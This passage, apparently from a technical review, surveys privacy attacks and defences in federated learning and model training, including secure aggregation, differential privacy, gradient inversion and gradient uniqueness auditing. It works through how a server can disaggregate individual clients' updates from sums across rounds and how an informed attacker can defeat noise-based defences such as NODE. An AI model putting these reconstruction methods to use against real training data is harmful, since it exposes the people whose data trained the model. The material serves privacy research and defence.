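| Fine-tuned at $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, training at $\varepsilon = 16$ kept only about a fifth of the improvement, although that drop was not statistically significant. Human raters found a larger difference: among the articles with better automatic scores, the source supported 54% of the claims from the model trained without noise and 32% of those from the private model. The private models often predicted the science articles' text slightly better on average while getting more facts wrong, so a developer who watches only the loss could miss the problem.

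Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a talk given that June, presented Google's tools for private fine-tuning. Accuracy can fall far less on simple tasks. On CelebA faces, it fell by one point at $\varepsilon = 16$.

### How secure aggregation hides one client's update

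Secure aggregation adds random masks that cancel in the sum. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for a one-weight model. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 50, clients 1 and 3 on 20, and clients 2 and 3 on 30:

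| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +50, +20 | 74 |
| 2 | 7 | −50, +30 | −13 |
| 3 | 1 | −20, −30 | −49 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a masked update looks completely random. The method in *DisAgg* is meant to be more efficient. Clients split their updates into secret shares, and a few clients add up the shares for the server.

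Secure aggregation still gives the server the exact sum of the clients' updates, which it could also calculate from two neighbouring global models. It therefore removes the server's extra access to individual updates and leaves it with roughly what any full-trajectory adversary has. How well the sum hides a client depends on how many others are in it. In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) ran a gradient-matching attack on clients with one image each. In their example, the reconstruction had a PSNR of 36.5 dB from one client's gradient, 18.8 dB from the sum of two, 13.9 dB from four and 6.1 dB from 32. Newer attacks can reconstruct data from larger sums.

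### How sums from different rounds give clients away

So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, show how a server can undo the protection without breaking any masks. Suppose clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, clients 2 and 3 in the next, and clients 1 and 3 in a third. If their updates stay at 4, 7 and 1, the server receives 11, 8 and 5. It can then solve for each client:

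$$u_1 = \frac{11 + 5 - 8}{2} = 4, \qquad u_2 = \frac{11 + 8 - 5}{2} = 7, \qquad u_3 = \frac{8 + 5 - 11}{2} = 1.$$

Updates normally change as the model learns. If all three shrink by 10% each round, the sums are 11, 7.2 and 4.05, and the same formulas give about 3.9, 7.1 and 0.1. The estimates of the two large updates are still nearly right, but the estimate of the smallest is badly wrong.

Adding more clients doesn't stop a server from separating their updates if it can wait enough rounds. When the server picks a fixed share of $N$ clients at random each round and each client's update stays the same, it can almost certainly separate all $N$ updates after $N$ rounds, as So and colleagues prove.

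Their calculation assumes that the server knows which clients took part in each round. Lam and colleagues showed that the server can sometimes work this out from the sums and ordinary usage statistics. The sums can be written as $G = PU$, where each row of $G$ is one round's sum, each row of $U$ is one client's update, and $P$ contains a 1 wherever a client took part in a round and a 0 elsewhere. Each column of $P$ is one client's record of participation, and it must be a linear combination of the columns of $G$. The server searches for such columns of zeros and ones that also match a count of how often that client trained, such as three times in rounds 1 to 10. Once it has $P$, it can solve for the individual updates in $U$.

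With 100 clients and 200 rounds, this recovered nearly all the attendance records if the server kept sending out the same model. That is active interference, and a client who keeps old models could notice it. When the model trained normally with a low learning rate, the result depended on how many steps each client took per round:

| Local steps per round | Attendance records recovered |
|---|---|
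| 16 or fewer | 100% |
| 32 | 30–52% |
| 64 or more | None |

The attack usually failed when the learning rate was ten times higher. It also needs at least as many rounds as clients. These limits make it poorly suited to Gboard, where a phone waited at least 561 rounds before taking part again. A few dozen hospitals that occasionally miss a round would be much easier to separate.

### Keeping clients in fixed groups

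So and colleagues propose dividing the clients into fixed groups of $T$ whose members take part together or not at all. The server can't separate the members of a group, however many sums it compares. But one absent member excludes the whole group. If each client is unavailable 10% of the time, a group of 4 misses 34% of rounds and a group of 12 misses 72%. In tests with 120 clients, 12 selected per round, groups of 3, 4 or 6 gave about the same accuracy as random selection, but groups of 12 did clearly worse.

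Secure aggregation gives each person less protection when the sum covers fewer people. In a group of two, the server sees the sum of both people's updates, and if one of them works with the server, it can subtract that person's update to recover the other's.

Later work still uses grouping. *When Secure Aggregation Falls Short* (2025) applies it to satellites that send their updates at different times. It treats differential privacy, too, as protecting only a single round. That is true of a guarantee stated for one round, but not of one that adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that, over multiple rounds, the servers learn nothing beyond each round's sum. The three-client attack uses only these sums, so the proof doesn't rule it out. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer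 Interfaces* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that secure aggregation reduces exposure in each round but doesn't limit the total leakage.

Noise limits what an observer can learn by comparing the sums. If the clients' shared noise makes the sums differentially private, any comparison is post-processing and can reveal no more than the total $\varepsilon$ allows.

### Larger batches and more local steps

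A larger batch blends more examples into each gradient, which removes the neurons that respond to only one of them. The batch size needed for protection has grown as attacks have improved. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, an earlier passive attack, SPEAR, recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs, and its successor, SPEAR++, recovered about 65 with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. Their own 2026 attack recovered 128 with the same number of neurons. A batch size that defeats today's attacks may therefore not defeat next year's, and an observer can store a trajectory until a better attack appears.

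Lam and colleagues' results show that extra local steps interfere with disaggregation. However, a server that sees an individual client's update can still use surrogate methods, which have reconstructed images after 250 hidden steps. Each new round also gives the server another pair of weights from the same client.

### Compression and gradient perturbation

Pruning, a form of compression, sends only the largest entries of a gradient and replaces the rest with zeros. Many systems save what they drop and add it to the next gradient so that training doesn't lose it, which means that an observer of every step eventually receives it too. Suppose a client's gradient is $(5, 2)$ at every step and the client sends one entry per step. It sends 5 at each of the first two steps, while the unsent second entry accumulates to 2 and then 4. At the third step the second entry is the larger one, so the client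 sends 6, the sum of that entry over all three steps.

Even compressing each gradient entry to its sign may not protect the training data. The MineGrad attack recovered whole short texts from little more than these signs, with the help of a server that chose the model's weights.

Ren and Zhang compare several such defences in one framework. One of them, Soteria, masks parts of the gradient in the last fully connected layer, but an attacker can still match the gradients of the other layers, which it leaves unchanged. Ren and Zhang propose NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient. The noise shrinks along with the gradient, so training can settle closer to the best solution than it would with constant noise. They report that NODE resists five inversion attacks with little loss of accuracy.

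NODE is weaker against an attacker who knows how it works. It keeps the cosine similarity between the true and the disturbed gradient at a fixed value. If that value is 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. An attacker with a guess at the whole batch can compute its gradient and check whether its similarity to the disturbed gradient is 0.1. In a model with a million weights, a wrong guess whose gradient has a similarity of 0.5 to the true one would have a similarity of about 0.05 to the disturbed one, give or take 0.001, so the attacker could reject it from a single step.

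An attacker can also reduce the noise by averaging repeated gradients. If a client sent the same gradient 100 times with fresh noise each time, the average would have a similarity of about 0.71 to the true gradient. Real gradients change between steps, so averaging would help less.

Ren and Zhang's safety condition doesn't detect either problem. It depends on how far the true data is from any data that would produce the disturbed gradient exactly. Adding a large, publicly known constant to the gradient would satisfy this condition, but an attacker could subtract the constant.

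### Restricting access

Publishing a checkpoint every thousand steps hides the individual gradients in between. An attacker can still prompt the early models and infer the missing steps in a short gap that covers few examples. For private data, it would make sense to leave closely spaced early checkpoints, such as Pythia's from steps 0, 1 and 2, out of the initial release, because each consecutive pair isolates one step on a nearly untrained network and downloaded copies can't be recalled.

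Withholding the optimiser's state hides the size of the gradients if the run used Adam, but plain gradient descent has no such state.

Training logs can reveal which records are vulnerable, even without the model's weights. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, ranked training images by the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their loss during training. Of the 250 images ranked highest, 61% were among those that a strong membership attack could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker could therefore use a stolen log to choose which records to target. Deleting the log does nothing against someone who has every iterate, because they can recalculate the loss of any candidate. It also deprives the developer of a way to find the people most at risk that takes little computation. Deleting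 batch lists is more useful, since the privacy accounting for random batches assumes that they stay secret.

Trusted hardware, as in the Gboard system that Daly and colleagues describe, hides the contents of the uploads from the operator, provided the hardware has no flaws. The released models still form a partial trajectory, so the Gboard system also adds noise.

Removing sensitive details before training protects them from every observer, because the model never trains on them. Any details the filter fails to recognise stay in the training data and remain exposed. Rashid and colleagues tested this kind of scrubbing alongside differential privacy and regularisation, and recommend that clients combine methods.

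### Measuring risk without adding noise

Developers who can't afford noise may still want to know which records are most exposed. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, which they revised in 2026, propose a score for this. At step $i$, the gradient uniqueness of example $j$ is

$$\mathrm{GNQ}_{ij} = g_{ij}^\top \Big(\sum_{k \ne j} g_{ik}\, g_{ik}^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} g_{ij},$$

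where $g_{ij}$ is the example's gradient and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The score is high when the gradient points in a direction that few other gradients share. Suppose the other gradients are $(3, 0)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $\lambda = 1$. The matrix in brackets then has 26 and 2 on its diagonal. A gradient of $(4, 0)$ scores $16/26$, or about 0.6, while $(0, 4)$, which is just as long, scores $16/2 = 8$.

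For a model with billions of weights, that matrix would be too large to use. Abdelghafar and colleagues compare each example only with the others in its batch, which lets them use the much smaller table $K$ of inner products between the batch's gradients. The score is $h_j/(1 - h_j)$, where $h_j$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $K(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$. On a small GPT-2 model, this method raised the time per step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds.

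The scores limit how much the final weights can reveal about whether an example was in the training data. The proof adds up what each step could reveal, treating the batch gradient as approximately Gaussian. If half of all possible examples are in the training set and batches are relatively small, a step with score $G$ contributes at most about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + G) - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2(1 + 2G) \text{ bits}.$$

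In the example, this is 0.06 bits for $(4, 0)$ and 0.56 bits for $(0, 4)$. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so its answer carries at most one bit. Two steps like the second would bring the limit to 1.12 bits, which makes it meaningless. Over a long run, the scores are more useful for ranking examples than as limits.

The scores predict well which sentences an attack can extract. Abdelghafar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd statements, then gave it the first 12 tokens of each. It completed all 20 of the highest-scoring sentences word for word, compared with 5 and 9 in two random samples of 20. The ranking wasn't perfect in a longer run on news articles, where the attack extracted 70% of the highest-scoring group and nearly 90% of the next.

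The limit covers only the final weights, so it doesn't extend to an observer of training. It also counts uncertainty about the other examples as protective noise. An informed adversary with the batch lists has no such uncertainty and can subtract the other examples' gradients. A sentence with a low score can also be one that the model completes perfectly because it is common knowledge. Measuring the risk doesn't reduce it. A developer still has to remove the exposed records or add noise, and removing some records changes the scores of the rest.

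### The defences compared

| Defence | Observer it stops | Does protection fade over rounds? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise | Anyone who sees only the noisy updates or models, but not the server | Yes, by an amount the developer can calculate in advance | Lower accuracy, more computing power |
| Local noise | The server as well | Yes, by a calculable amount | Far more noise in the sum |
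| Secure aggregation with shared noise | The server, if enough clients are honest | Yes, by a calculable amount | Lower accuracy, extra communication |
| Secure aggregation alone | A server looking for one client's update in one round | Yes, if participants change and updates stay similar | Extra communication |
| Fixed client groups | A server comparing sums to isolate one client | Not within a group, but the group's sum stays exposed | More missed rounds |
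| Larger batches | Attacks that need few examples per step | Yes, if examples return in different batches | More memory per step |
| More local steps | Attacks that need each gradient separately | Partly, since every round gives a new pair of weights | Less exact training |
| Compression | Attacks that need the whole gradient at once | Yes, especially if dropped entries return later | Some accuracy |
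| Noise at right angles to the gradient | Attacks that take the disturbed gradient at face value | Yes, if gradients repeat | Less accuracy lost than with constant noise |
| Fewer checkpoints, no optimiser state | Outsiders trying to invert single steps | Yes, with each further release | Less value to researchers |
| Deleted logs | A thief who can't get the checkpoints | No | Harder audits |
| Trusted hardware | The operator of the training system | Yes, with each released model | Special hardware |
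| Gradient uniqueness | Nobody | Does not apply | About 11% more time per step |
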